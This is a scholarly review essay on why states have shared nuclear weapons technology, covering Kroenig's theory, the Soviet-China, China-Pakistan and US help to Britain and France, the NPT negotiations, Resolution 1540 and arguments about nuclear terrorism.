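Political scientists have far more data on civilian nuclear trade than on assistance with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states used them to strengthen their allies and to improve relations with the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies favoured other democracies. Concern about proliferation explained very little about who signed these agreements.

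Kroenig and Fuhrmann agree about the role of common enemies but differ about how a supplier's power affects its willingness to share nuclear technology. Superpowers were major suppliers of civilian nuclear technology, and Fuhrmann expects them to favour their friends. This seriously challenges Kroenig's view if states share weapons technology for the same reasons. They may not, because a supplier can sell a friend a power reactor under inspection without giving up much freedom of action, but would give up a good deal more by sharing a bomb design.

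Kroenig later tested two theories against each other, using the record of how great powers treated other countries' nuclear programmes from 1945 to 2000. One was that great powers oppose nuclear weapons for enemies but tolerate them for friends, and the other was that they oppose them in any country where they could use force. Both had some support, but the second did significantly better. The test covered opposition to nuclear programmes as well as help for them, so it gives only indirect evidence about why states share.

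In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe argues that suppliers compete mainly for market share, which lets a buyer play them off against one another to get lower prices and looser conditions. The great powers try to regulate this market, and she expects them to succeed most often when one power dominates the world and least often when several powers compete.

Gheorghe counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974 and two between 1975 and 1990. From 1991 to 2014, one more acquired them and one gave them up. The decline fits her theory, but the first seven include the United States, which built its bomb before a nuclear market existed. The market explains deals such as Germany's sale of enrichment technology to Brazil better than it explains Soviet help to China, because China had no other seller.

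Michael also objects that Kroenig neglects money, and cites North Korea's help to Syria and Russia's to Iran. Both were mainly reactor projects, which Kroenig deliberately leaves out. Michael's stronger example is A. Q. Khan's network, which he thinks was held together by money. Kroenig says senior Pakistani officials backed Khan because bombs in Iran, Libya and North Korea would hurt the United States, when Washington and Islamabad were estranged. But he dates the first transfers to 1987, when Pakistan was still receiving large amounts of American aid, so estrangement may explain the later sales but not the first ones.

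Kroenig's model treats each state as a single actor, but Wellerstein points out that a sum that is trivial for a state can be very tempting for an individual official. Politicians may also have motives other than money. Shen and Xia explain the 1957 accord by Khrushchev's need for Mao's support against his rivals in Moscow, which a theory based on military power and enemies would miss.

*Inter-Continental Rebellion* (2026) finds that France, Canada and West Germany sent sensitive technology to Asia in the 1970s partly because of how each understood its role in the nuclear market and what it considered acceptable. This might help explain why some suppliers were slow to recognise the danger, but it is less useful for the four main cases, where the supplier knew the recipient wanted the help for weapons.

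### How the theories fare on the four main cases

| Explanation | Soviet Union to China | China to Pakistan | United States to Britain | United States to France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier could not invade the recipient (Kroenig) | No | Partly: they share a border, but it runs through high mountains | No | No |
| Common enemy (Kroenig) | Yes: the United States | Yes: India | Yes: the Soviet Union | Yes: the Soviet Union |
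| Supplier did not depend on a superpower (Kroenig) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competition for followers (Colgan and Miller) | Good for the 1955 reactor offer, weaker for the 1957 bomb promise | Poor | Partial: Sputnik made Western unity more urgent | Partial: Kissinger feared a hostile European bloc |
| Allies, enemies of enemies and fellow democracies (extending Fuhrmann) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
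| Leaders' own politics | Good for the timing in 1957 | Little evidence | Little evidence | Explains the secrecy better than the help |
| Money | Poor: Moscow lent China much of the equipment | Poor: the uranium became a gift, though China got centrifuge technology | Weak: missile sales came later | Little evidence |

Kroenig's prediction about relative power fits these cases poorly. Three of the four suppliers could have invaded the recipient, at least on paper. The Soviet case fits worst because Moscow was helping a neighbour get its first bomb. Kroenig replies that Moscow wanted to strengthen China after the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, when it feared an American attack on the mainland. This may explain the further nuclear agreement of September 1958. But Moscow had promised the enrichment equipment and the sample bomb in October 1957, ten months before the crisis began with the shelling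 of Jinmen.

A common enemy is a much better explanation, since there was one in all four cases. But suppliers also refused help when they shared the same enemy. Khrushchev turned Mao down in 1954 and agreed in 1957, and both times the United States was their common enemy. Washington refused France in 1964 and helped it from 1971, with the Soviet Union as the shared enemy throughout. A common enemy seems to make help possible, but the timing depended more on particular leaders and events, such as Khrushchev's fight for power, Sputnik and Nixon's election.

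Fuhrmann's criteria also fit all four cases, but they would fit dozens of alliances in which no state shared nuclear weapons technology. Money was at most a minor motive in each of the four.

### American help and Kroenig's definition

Kroenig's list does not include the United States as a supplier, because Britain and France already had the bomb when it helped them. Leon Sigal, who reviewed the book in *Pacific Affairs*, reports a further reason, that American help was confined to delivery vehicles. But Britain also received warhead designs and fissile material, and France probably got some advice on warheads.

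Leaving these cases out appears to help Kroenig's theory, because counting them would make the most powerful state in the world a supplier twice. But the history also partly supports him, since after the war the United States helped each ally's weapons programme only once that ally had a bomb. By then it had already lost whatever freedom of action a British or French bomb could take from it, so F was close to zero, and helping to improve an ally's arsenal was an easier decision than helping to create one.

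American help to Britain during the Second World War is harder to dismiss. Wellerstein notes that the United States essentially accepted that Britain's part in the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, would lead to a British bomb. Britain had no bomb then, but the United States was still building its own, and Kroenig's data on suppliers begin in 1951, so they do not cover this help.

Because of this exclusion, Kroenig's finding that powerful states rarely share applies only to a recipient's first bomb, and should not be used to predict how a superpower will treat an ally that already has nuclear weapons. His prediction also rests on the supplier's ability to invade the recipient, which is a poor measure of what the supplier loses by sharing with a close ally. The United States could have invaded Britain in 1958, for example, but no president wanted to.

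Kroenig's list also omits some smaller suppliers. He names only France as Israel's supplier, but according to the National Security Archive, Norway secretly agreed in June 1959 to sell Israel heavy water, which the Dimona reactor needed, and the sale went through Britain.

### How much can so few cases show?

Kroenig's list of 12 recipients contains 14 supplier-recipient pairs. France is the supplier in five of them, and China and Pakistan in three each, so anything unusual about French export policy could look like a general law. The French cases also differ from one another. France helped Israel against Egypt, but in 1980 it supplied Egypt with reprocessing technology. It also helped Japan and Taiwan, where it is hard to see which rival it meant to constrain. France could not have invaded either country, so it had little to lose by helping them, and it may have done so for commercial reasons.

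Coding decisions matter when there are so few transfers. If Khan acted for himself, as Pakistan's government maintained, the three Pakistani pairs don't count as state transfers, which leaves only 11. Kroenig's companion study of whether help leads to a bomb has a similar weakness. Its result held when he removed any one of China, Israel or Pakistan, but lost statistical significance when he removed any two. In a footnote, he calls this unsurprising because only one positive case was left.

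Kroenig describes his theory as probabilistic, so it allows for some exceptions, but Wellerstein found it hard to say what that meant in practice. The supplier and recipient shared an enemy in cases as different as Israel and Pakistan, so Sigal goes too far in wondering whether each case is so particular that generalising might get in the way of understanding it. Still, the statistics add less to the case histories than they seem to.

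Predictions about later events would be a better test of Kroenig's theory. He suggested in his 2009 article that China was becoming more careful about nuclear exports as it modernised its forces and began to consider using them abroad. China did become more careful, but it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and wanted American reactors, so his theory is not the only explanation. In his Cato talk, he argued that Russia and China had less to fear from a nuclear-armed Iran than the United States did, and that American officials would struggle to win their help. Both countries nevertheless joined the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's enrichment programme.

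## What did the help achieve, and what did it cost the suppliers?

Kroenig's theory assumes that nuclear help lets recipients build a bomb sooner. If a recipient would have built one just as quickly alone, the supplier loses little by helping.

### Does help speed up a bomb programme?

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig tested this assumption with data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He used a Cox proportional-hazards model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the chance that a country without the bomb gets it in a given year.

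Kroenig allowed for differences in income, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade, and found that sensitive nuclear assistance multiplied the hazard of getting the bomb by about eight. With help, a country that had a 1 percent chance of getting the bomb in a given year would have about an 8 percent chance. Among the 18 countries with weapons programmes, help multiplied the hazard by a little over four. Industry mattered more than help. In the main model, countries that made their own steel and could generate plenty of electricity had about 30 times the hazard of those that did not.

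The estimates of help's effect are very imprecise. Kroenig's standard errors imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 28 times for all countries, and 1.1 to 17 times for those with weapons programmes. They rest on only three successes among the twelve recipients in his data, although a fourth recipient, North Korea, tested a bomb in 2006.

Suppliers also do not choose recipients at random. A government that asks for a reprocessing plant may already want a bomb and be able to build one without help. Kroenig partly addressed this problem by analysing countries with weapons programmes separately, which roughly halved the estimated effect. He also matched countries that had received help with similar ones that had not, and in that comparison help multiplied the hazard by about 13. But he could match countries only on things he had measured, such as income and rivalries, and not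 on how determined their leaders or how good their physicists were.

Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler (2010), in "Replication data for: Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation", report that the effect of nuclear assistance on proliferation mostly disappears if the model includes a broader index of national power, combining population, industry and military strength. Their objection is plausible for China, a huge country that looks weak when measured only by income per person. It is harder to see how it would account for Israel, which is small.

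Dates are another difficulty. Montgomery and Sagan (2009) argue in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* that nobody can say exactly when many nuclear programmes began or finished, and that researchers seldom test enough alternative dates. Kroenig, for example, dates Pakistan's first weapon to 1990, although American intelligence had reports of one in 1985. But he got similar results when he tried other dates.

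Research on civilian help is no more settled. Matthew Fuhrmann's article *Spreading Temptation* (2009) seems to contradict Kroenig's finding on foreign help with reactors. Fuhrmann found that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced security threats. But Kroenig looked at whether a country had ever had foreign help to build a reactor, while Fuhrmann looked at civilian cooperation agreements, which cover much more.

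Alexander Montgomery argues that foreign help can slow a weapons programme. He found that states that succeeded without help did so faster than those that had it, according to *The Nuclear Renaissance and International Security*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the 2013 book containing his argument. He thinks engineers who receive ready-made technology may never gain the practical knowledge that comes from developing it themselves.

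The reviewer objected that Montgomery counted the Soviet Union, Britain and France as unassisted, although they had gained knowledge from the wartime American project by spying on it or working in it. There is also a selection problem, but in the opposite direction. Countries with strong industry and science can build a bomb quickly and need less help, while those that struggle seek it. Help would then be associated with slow programmes even if it sped up every one of them.

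Management may explain why help works in some countries and not others. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that well-run projects can use foreign help to move much faster, but badly run ones get little from it and may fall behind. Of the 17 serious weapons projects he counts, all seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later ones succeeded, and they took about 17 years, even though more nuclear equipment was on sale by then. Hymans blames leaders who overrule their scientists.

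Libya is his best example. It bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale enrichment plant from A. Q. Khan's network and also received a bomb design, yet made almost no progress. When international inspectors came to take the equipment away, much of it was still in its packing crates. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable (2013), the reviewer Gaurav Kampani questioned the wider theory, doubting that the evidence linked failed programmes to meddling leaders. Libya also had few trained engineers, so its failure does not show whether its leaders' meddling was to blame.

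Help probably raises the odds of success for a country that already has capable scientists and lets them work, but the statistics don't show by how much.

### How much did Soviet help do for China?

China is a useful test because the Soviet Union stopped helping partway through. On 16 October 1964, four years after the last Soviet nuclear specialists left, China exploded a bomb with the force of about 22,000 tons of TNT. The official Chinese history credits the country's "single-handed efforts". *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reports that Soviet leaders and scientists claimed their help had saved China at least 15 years, but the essay rejects that claim.

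The Soviets helped China most with fissile material. China's first bomb used uranium from the Lanzhou enrichment plant, which Soviet engineers had helped build. Ichikawa relays a Russian account that Moscow also sent an electromagnetic separator, another kind of enrichment machine, with 250 tons of magnets. Soviet engineers had removed it from their own Atomic Energy Institute. A few days before the Chinese test, Khrushchev told the Japanese politician Aiichiro Fujiyama that "we provided them with the equipment for producing nuclear fuel".

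Soviet training mattered too, but its effect is harder to measure. Shen and Xia write that the joint institute at Dubna largely laid the foundation for the Chinese weapons programme in theory and personnel. But China already had some excellent physicists. In their 1954 letter proposing help for China, Kurchatov and his minister named several of them, including former students of Max Born and Wolfgang Pauli, two of the founders of quantum mechanics.

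Chinese scientists did most of the weapon design themselves. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), China's nuclear industry ministry had to rely on the country's own capabilities from the second half of 1959, and its weapons institute began research on the bomb in early 1960. The designers could draw on the Soviet lectures of 1958 but had neither the sample bomb nor its blueprints. Evgeny Negin, one of the lecturers, and a colleague later wrote that the Soviet mission had done "almost everything", though they admitted that some mysteries remained for the Chinese.

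Other engineers had to get the Lanzhou plant working without Soviet advice. They did so during a famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward, when many people in the nuclear programme were starving. An earlier political campaign had sent 30 percent of Peking University's physics graduates into exile in the countryside.

*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* concludes that China did not depend on Soviet help. It cites a study by Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, who found that the Soviets never handed over the initial designs they had promised for the research reactor, and that China was still on course to test a bomb in 1964 or 1965 after Soviet help ended. But this does not show that China could have kept to that schedule without any Soviet help, because it already had most of an enrichment plant by the time the Soviet specialists left.

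The Soviet claim that the help saved China 15 years also looks wrong, at least as a matter of engineering. It implies that China would have needed until 1979 to build a bomb alone, but its scientists took only four years to solve the problems the Soviets left them. A few years seems a more reasonable guess.

Saving even a few years could have mattered a great deal. Hymans points out that China tested its bomb three years ahead of its original target, and that Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966. If the bomb had not been ready by then, Hymans thinks, China probably would still not have had one ten years later, because its top scientists would have been working on pig farms, as happened with the nuclear submarine project. Hymans uses this argument to credit Nie Rongzhen, who ran the programme and protected his experts, but it applies equally well to the Soviet plant at Lanzhou. If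 the plant saved China three years, then without it China might have had no bomb until the late 1970s, instead of testing one in 1964.

### When the recipient becomes an enemy

Khrushchev's reward for the 1957 agreement was Mao's political support, and it did not last. The cost lasted much longer.

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao (Damansky in Russian), a disputed island in the Ussuri River. The two sides fought there again on 15 March, and in August they clashed on the border of Xinjiang, the western region that contains China's nuclear test site. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead.

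The Soviet Union began to hint that it might destroy the Chinese programme. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. In September Victor Louis, a Moscow journalist with links to Soviet intelligence, wrote in a London newspaper about a possible strike. No attack took place, and historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders seriously considered one or only wanted to frighten China into border talks, which began that October.

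Moscow gained one advantage from its engineers' work on the Chinese nuclear complex. The Nuclear Museum says that the Soviet Union knew the precise location of every site, and that China feared an attack on them after the two countries fell out. Beijing ordered a new, secret weapon design centre at Zitong, with many of its buildings underground. A supplier's knowledge of its partner's plants therefore goes out of date once the partner has reason to build new ones in secret.

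During the border dispute in 1969, Soviet leaders had to consider Chinese nuclear retaliation. Soviet nuclear help did not cause the dispute, but if it brought the Chinese bomb forward by even a few years, then without that help China might not have had the bomb by 1969. None of the other three recipients became an enemy of its supplier. Geography made that less likely for Britain and France, and Pakistan and China still had India as a common rival.

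### When the recipient passes the help on

Pakistan did not turn against China, but the Chinese bomb design ended up in Libya. Laufer identifies it as the design of the bomb China exploded in its fourth nuclear test, in 1966. A. Q. Khan obtained the blueprints in the early 1980s, and Libya received a set in late 2001 or early 2002. The papers reportedly had Chinese notes in the margins and a remark that "Munir's bomb would be bigger". This probably referred to Munir Ahmad Khan, A. Q. Khan's rival at the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, and it suggests that the papers passed through A. Q. Khan's circle rather than coming straight from China.

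Other countries may have been offered or given the design. In 1995 inspectors in Iraq found a memo describing a 1990 offer from Khan to sell a bomb design. The Iraqis apparently suspected a trap and turned the offer down, and investigators never established whether the memo was authentic. Kroenig noted in 2009 that many people suspected Pakistan of giving a design to Iran and North Korea, but that there was no firm evidence.

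The retransfer to Libya did China little harm, because Libya was far away and never came close to building the bomb. The discovery mainly embarrassed Beijing, because it supported what American officials had suspected for two decades. If North Korea did get the design, the harm could be much greater, since a nuclear-armed neighbour can draw China into a war.

A design is harder to control than fissile material. China could have said yes when Khan asked in 1985 whether it wanted its uranium back, but asking for the drawings back would have achieved little, because Pakistan could have kept copies. Pakistan could also give the design to any number of countries without losing it, while it could use each kilogram of uranium only once.

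China's help to Pakistan constrained India, as China had wanted, but it also gave India a reason to build an open nuclear arsenal. After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton to justify the tests, and one of his reasons was that China had helped Pakistan get the bomb.

### How much control did the suppliers keep?

| Recipient | Main help | Could it manage without more help? | What control the supplier kept |
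|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Warhead designs, then complete missiles | Only at great cost, because it had no missile of its own | Control of missile supply, but no veto over a launch |
| France | Advice on its own designs | Yes, but more slowly | The ability to delay further advice |
| China | Plants, equipment and training | Yes, after finishing the work itself | Almost none after 1960 |
| Pakistan | Enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design | Yes, once it could enrich enough uranium | Little, apart from a shared interest in opposing India |

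The form of the help explains part of this pattern. Britain has the least independent arsenal because it relies on finished missiles that need maintenance and eventual replacement. Its submarines collect their Trident missiles from an American base in Georgia, where the US Navy also services them. A plant creates the same kind of dependence only while the recipient still needs the supplier's parts and engineers. Khrushchev withdrew both in 1960, which slowed China down but left him with no more help he could threaten to withdraw. Knowledge gives the supplier the least control, because the recipient can keep using it after the two governments fall out.

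But finished goods do not always make the recipient dependent. The uranium China gave Pakistan was ready to use in a weapon, but it gave China no lasting control. Pakistan had first enriched uranium in 1978, and by the mid-1980s it had made enough highly enriched uranium for its own weapon. It matters more whether the recipient will later need something else that it cannot make itself or buy from another supplier. Kissinger understood this when he gave France help in small amounts. Even so, the prospect of more advice did not stop France from opposing American policy during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war.

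Control over an ally's arsenal also does not guarantee influence over its government. Britain depended on American missiles in the 1960s but refused President Johnson's requests to send troops to Vietnam. Washington could have threatened to stop supplying Polaris missiles, but carrying out the threat would have damaged a force it wanted NATO to have.

A supplier can also learn about the recipient by helping it. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* presents a mathematical model of technical help for countries that may want nuclear weapons. In the model, help brings the recipient closer to a bomb and weakens the donor's bargaining position, but it also shows the donor how competent the recipient's scientists are, so the donor can judge what else to offer. Suppliers may have learned this way in some of the weapons cases too. The Americans would have learned a good deal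 from the French atomic data that Galley offered to open to them, and Soviet specialists saw the Chinese programme from the inside. But neither supplier seems to have helped mainly to gain information.

Four cases are too few to separate the effect of the form of help from the effect of the relationship behind it. Britain could accept American missiles because its leaders trusted the United States to keep supplying them, and because buying them was cheaper than developing its own. De Gaulle refused the same missile, so France's independence resulted partly from his policy as well as from the form of American help.

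## How did governments aid allied bomb programmes while opposing terrorist access?

The United States and Britain still exchange nuclear weapon designs under a 1958 agreement that now includes a warning against the spread of such knowledge. The preamble to the UK and US governments' *Agreement for Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (2014) reaffirms that the spread of atomic weapons technology, "potentially including State and sub-State actors", endangers both nations. It also states the governments' belief that they can share this technology with each other "without risk".

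The warning is fairly recent. *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (Butler, 2004) reproduces the text as it stood before that year's amendment, and the warning is not in it. President George W. Bush sent the amendment to Congress on 14 June 2004, saying it was "in our interest to continue to assist" Britain with its nuclear force. Less than seven weeks earlier, his government had voted in the UN Security Council for a resolution to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists.

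The two governments could reasonably deny any contradiction, because American help with British warheads creates no new nuclear state and the agreement restricts retransfer. But in the preamble they object to the spread of the technology because it endangers them. They do not claim that it is wrong for one government to help another build nuclear weapons, which would contradict an agreement that arranges such help.

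### How the NPT spared NATO's arrangements

American and Soviet negotiators also accommodated existing alliances when they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States had kept nuclear weapons in Europe since 1954, and in a war the president could release them for allied forces to use. Washington had proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that several NATO countries would own and crew together. American officials hoped the fleet would give West Germany a say in nuclear strategy without giving it a bomb of its own.

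*The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) reconstructs the NPT negotiations, mainly from American and NATO papers. In September 1965 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty that would bar non-nuclear states from any part in owning, controlling or using nuclear weapons. Spurgeon Keeny, who worked for the US National Security Council, thought this would outlaw NATO's existing arrangements. But he guessed that Moscow might drop the wording if Washington gave up the Multilateral Force, and that is roughly what happened.

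President Lyndon Johnson defined proliferation narrowly. In a January 1966 letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, he wrote that proliferation occurred when a non-nuclear country acquired its own nuclear capability, or could fire nuclear weapons without the agreement of an existing nuclear power. By that definition, training allied crews to use American bombs was not proliferation as long as the bombs could not be used without an American president's approval.

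Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, met in New York that September. Gromyko wanted to ban transfers to alliances as well as to individual countries, because he saw the Multilateral Force as West Germany's way to the bomb. According to the Soviet record of the talks, *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), William Foster, the American arms control director, said such a ban would not conflict with American law but would upset the allies. He suggested banning transfers to anyone "whomsoever", a word that could cover alliances without singling them out. The final treaty bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever". The negotiators were thinking about NATO, but the wording now also covers terrorist groups.

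Gromyko told Rusk that he would not ask for a ban on consultation between allies, because the treaty should list only what it prohibited. Over the next few days Soviet negotiators dropped their proposed bans on "access" to nuclear weapons, on sharing training information and on stationing the weapons in allied countries. Both sides agreed that the treaty would not apply in a general war. The United States gave up a joint fleet that few of its allies still wanted, and kept its existing arrangements. Johnson approved the draft but reportedly thought there was less than one chance in a hundred that the Soviets would accept it.

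American officials sought Soviet silence on this understanding instead of writing it into the treaty. In *Questions Most Likely to be Asked* (1967), a set of prepared answers about the treaty, they wrote that the Soviets understood the American interpretations but would not publicly approve of NATO's arrangements. On 28 April 1967 Foster gave his Soviet counterpart a written summary of the interpretations. The Soviets accepted the paper without comment and, according to Alberque, did not mention NATO again in the formal negotiations.

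The silence lasted until 2014, when Russia began to claim that NATO's nuclear sharing breaches the treaty. Alberque, who worked for NATO when he wrote his study, replies that the two governments drafted the text precisely to fit NATO's arrangements. *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025), from the Russian research institute PIR Center, accepts only that there was a tacit agreement not to question the American reading in public.

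The Soviet record partly supports the Russian view. In it, Gromyko sets consultation aside but does not approve a wartime handover of weapons. Yet NATO's plans were public, and Moscow signed a treaty after removing the words that would have banned them. Moscow also planned to arm Polish forces with nuclear weapons in a war. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin cited the American practice to justify stationing Russian weapons in Belarus.

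Some critics noticed at the time that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let nuclear powers help each other. In April 1968 Robert Rochlin, an official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, attended a conference in London and sent his director a list of 19 criticisms he had heard there. The memo, *List of Criticisms of NPT* (Rochlin, 1968), begins with the complaint that Article I did not stop anyone from helping a nuclear-weapon state with its weapons. The negotiators did not change the wording, and the United States could go on helping Britain.

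### Did the superpowers collude?

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked because the superpowers colluded. Their account combines two older ideas. In a "grand bargain", most states willingly give up the bomb in return for benefits such as help with civilian nuclear power. In a "cartel", the states that have the bomb force others to do without it. Coe and Vaynman think coercion was practical only because most states complied willingly, which left few holdouts. Washington and Moscow also had to cooperate, since a state under pressure from one could otherwise turn to the other.

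Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers began to collude after they saw how nuclear weapons disrupted their alliances, which gave each a reason to restrain its clients. They support this with the history of the negotiations and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke its rules.

The New York talks fit this account well. Rusk told Gromyko that the United States and NATO each had their own reasons for never letting West Germany fire nuclear weapons, and asked him to keep the remark out of the official record. The cooperation continued after the treaty came into force. In September 1974, a few months after India's nuclear test, President Gerald Ford and Henry Kissinger discussed proliferation with Gromyko in the Oval Office, according to the Office of the Historian. The United States still had its secret missile programme with France at the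 time.

The theory fits the Soviet break with China better than it fits the other three cases. Khrushchev cited the test-ban talks as his reason for withholding the sample bomb, putting an agreement with his rivals ahead of a promise to his most important ally. But China built the bomb anyway, and the superpowers did not act together to stop it. Soviet leaders learned their lesson too late to affect China's programme, though it may have made them stricter with other allies.

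The collusion theory is compatible with American help to Britain and France but does little to explain it. The help created no new nuclear state, and Moscow had mainly wanted to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany. Kennedy worried that a French bomb would tempt the Germans, which is closer to what Coe and Vaynman describe, but Nixon set that worry aside and helped France without telling Moscow.

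Pakistan is the hardest case for the theory that the superpowers colluded against proliferation. China, its supplier, belonged to neither superpower's camp by then and had not joined the treaty. If collusion had been working, Washington would have restrained Pakistan, its client, to serve the goal it shared with Moscow. Instead, Reagan waived sanctions because he wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. The superpowers could cooperate against proliferation as long as neither needed the proliferating country for something more urgent.

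The treaty may still have prevented much proliferation. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) notes that American intelligence had once warned of as many as 15 countries with reasons to build the bomb, and that only five more had built one since 1968. One of the five is Israel, which could already assemble a weapon in 1967. Unlike earlier studies, Coe and Vaynman credit the regime with substantially reducing proliferation. It is hard to know how many countries would have built the bomb without it.

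### What Resolution 1540 requires

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on assistance does not clearly cover terrorists or other armed groups, and the treaty did little to stop private smugglers. In February 2004 A. Q. Khan confessed on Pakistani television to selling nuclear technology. On 28 April the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every member of the United Nations, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined the treaty.

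Governments must not support non-state actors that try to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. They must also outlaw such attempts, guard and account for dangerous materials, and control exports and borders.

The resolution does not stop one government from helping another. Its fifth paragraph does not change the rights and duties of NPT members. A government outside the treaty could therefore give another government a bomb design without breaking the resolution's ban on support.

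| Transfer | Under the NPT, for its nuclear-weapon states | Under Resolution 1540's ban on support |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon design help to a recognised nuclear-weapon state | Permitted | Not covered |
| Help with a non-nuclear-weapon state's first bomb | Banned | Not covered |
| Stationing a weapon in an allied country under the owner's custody | Permitted on the American reading; Russia disputes NATO's arrangements | Not covered |
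| A finished weapon for an armed group | Banned | Banned |
| Weapon design help to an armed group | Not clearly covered | Banned |

The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If Khan acted alone, as Pakistan maintained, he fits this definition, and his sales were what the Security Council wanted to stop. But his customers were governments, and he may not have been a non-state actor himself if Pakistani leaders authorised the sales, as Kroenig argues.

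### Why proxies get rockets but not bombs

States have armed proxies for decades. The United States gave the Afghan resistance anti-aircraft missiles in the 1980s, and Iran has supplied Hezbollah in Lebanon with rockets. No state is known to have given such a group a nuclear weapon.

Fear of retaliation is the best-known explanation. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) point out that a leader who didn't fear retaliation could attack directly, so using terrorists makes sense only for one who fears it and expects to stay anonymous. They therefore ask how often investigators identify the people behind terrorist attacks.

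Lieber and Press's data cover more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*. Researchers could name the attacker in only 40 to 45 percent of all cases, but the rate rose with the number of deaths. It was 73 percent for attacks that killed at least 100 people, and 97 percent (36 out of 37) for attacks that killed ten or more on the territory of the United States or a major ally. Governments spend far more on finding the culprit after a terrible attack. *The Sham of All Fears* (Lieber and Press, 2013) credits this record to intelligence and diplomacy more than to laboratory analysis of bomb debris.

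Victims would also have to connect the group to its sponsor. Lieber and Press think this would be easy because few states sponsor terrorism and most groups have only one or two sponsors. Of those states, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A sponsor would also want a partner it had trusted for years, and intelligence agencies would know about such a long partnership.

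The 97 percent figure is based on only 37 attacks. If the attacks were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 86 percent to almost 100. The figure also measures how often investigators identified the group responsible, and there is no comparable figure for identifying a hidden state sponsor. But a sponsor would be risking its own destruction, so even a much lower chance of discovery should deter it. The victim might also retaliate without waiting for proof.

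Besides risking retaliation, a state that gave an armed group a nuclear weapon could lose control of the group. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, asks why a state would give a group so much power when it could control the group more easily with limited conventional arms. A group that fires rockets soon needs more of them, so it stays dependent on its sponsor, much as Britain depends on the United States for missiles. A group with a nuclear weapon could ignore or threaten its sponsor, and might need no further supplies.

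Rogue officials are a serious problem for Lieber and Press's argument because, as Leah points out, it assumes the material comes from a state and not from an individual such as Khan. A reader of *The Sham of All Fears* asked whether Pakistan or Iran could escape punishment by blaming part of its own security service. Press replied by imagining an adviser proposing this plan to Iran's supreme leader, and predicted that the leader would have the adviser hanged. That is a good answer if the leader plans the transfer, but he might know nothing about it. The Belfer Center's *Two Worrisome Cases* reports that the United States acted twice after the attacks of September 2001 to break up networks of Pakistani nuclear insiders who were helping outsiders try to build bombs.

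A government close to collapse may also be hard to deter, because its leaders have less to lose and may not control their weapons. Sokolski and Tertrais's *Nuclear Weapons* collects four histories of governments that came close to losing control of their arsenals in political crises. In April 1961, for example, French generals in Algeria revolted while a nuclear device was in the Sahara awaiting a test. Press conceded that a rogue commander might get a bomb if Iran's government fell, but said this was not the deliberate transfer he and Lieber had studied. Their conclusion is therefore narrower than some of their critics assume. It gives good reason to doubt that a stable government would give terrorists a nuclear weapon, but little reason to dismiss the risk of theft.

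Their argument is weaker for weapons that are harder to trace than a nuclear bomb. A sponsor's expected punishment is roughly the punishment multiplied by the chance that the victim identifies the sponsor. If a sponsor rates the punishment for an attack at 100, a 97 percent chance of being identified makes the expected punishment 97, while a 40 percent chance makes it 40. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States, and the FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect, an American army scientist. Governments can hide their part in cyberattacks by leaving the work to outsiders. *Honing Cyber Attribution* addresses this problem by examining when states are likely to do so.

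Anonymity is not the main reason states supply rockets. Iran is widely known to arm Hezbollah, and it could accept being identified because the likely punishment for a rocket attack was far smaller than for a nuclear one.

### Principle or interest?

Governments had a principled case for treating allies and terrorists differently. An allied state has territory, a population and leaders whom others can hold responsible, while a terrorist group may have little that anyone can threaten. This is a fair reason to share a warhead design with Britain but not al-Qaeda, though it does not explain why Washington tolerated Pakistan's programme in the 1980s and cut off aid in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan.

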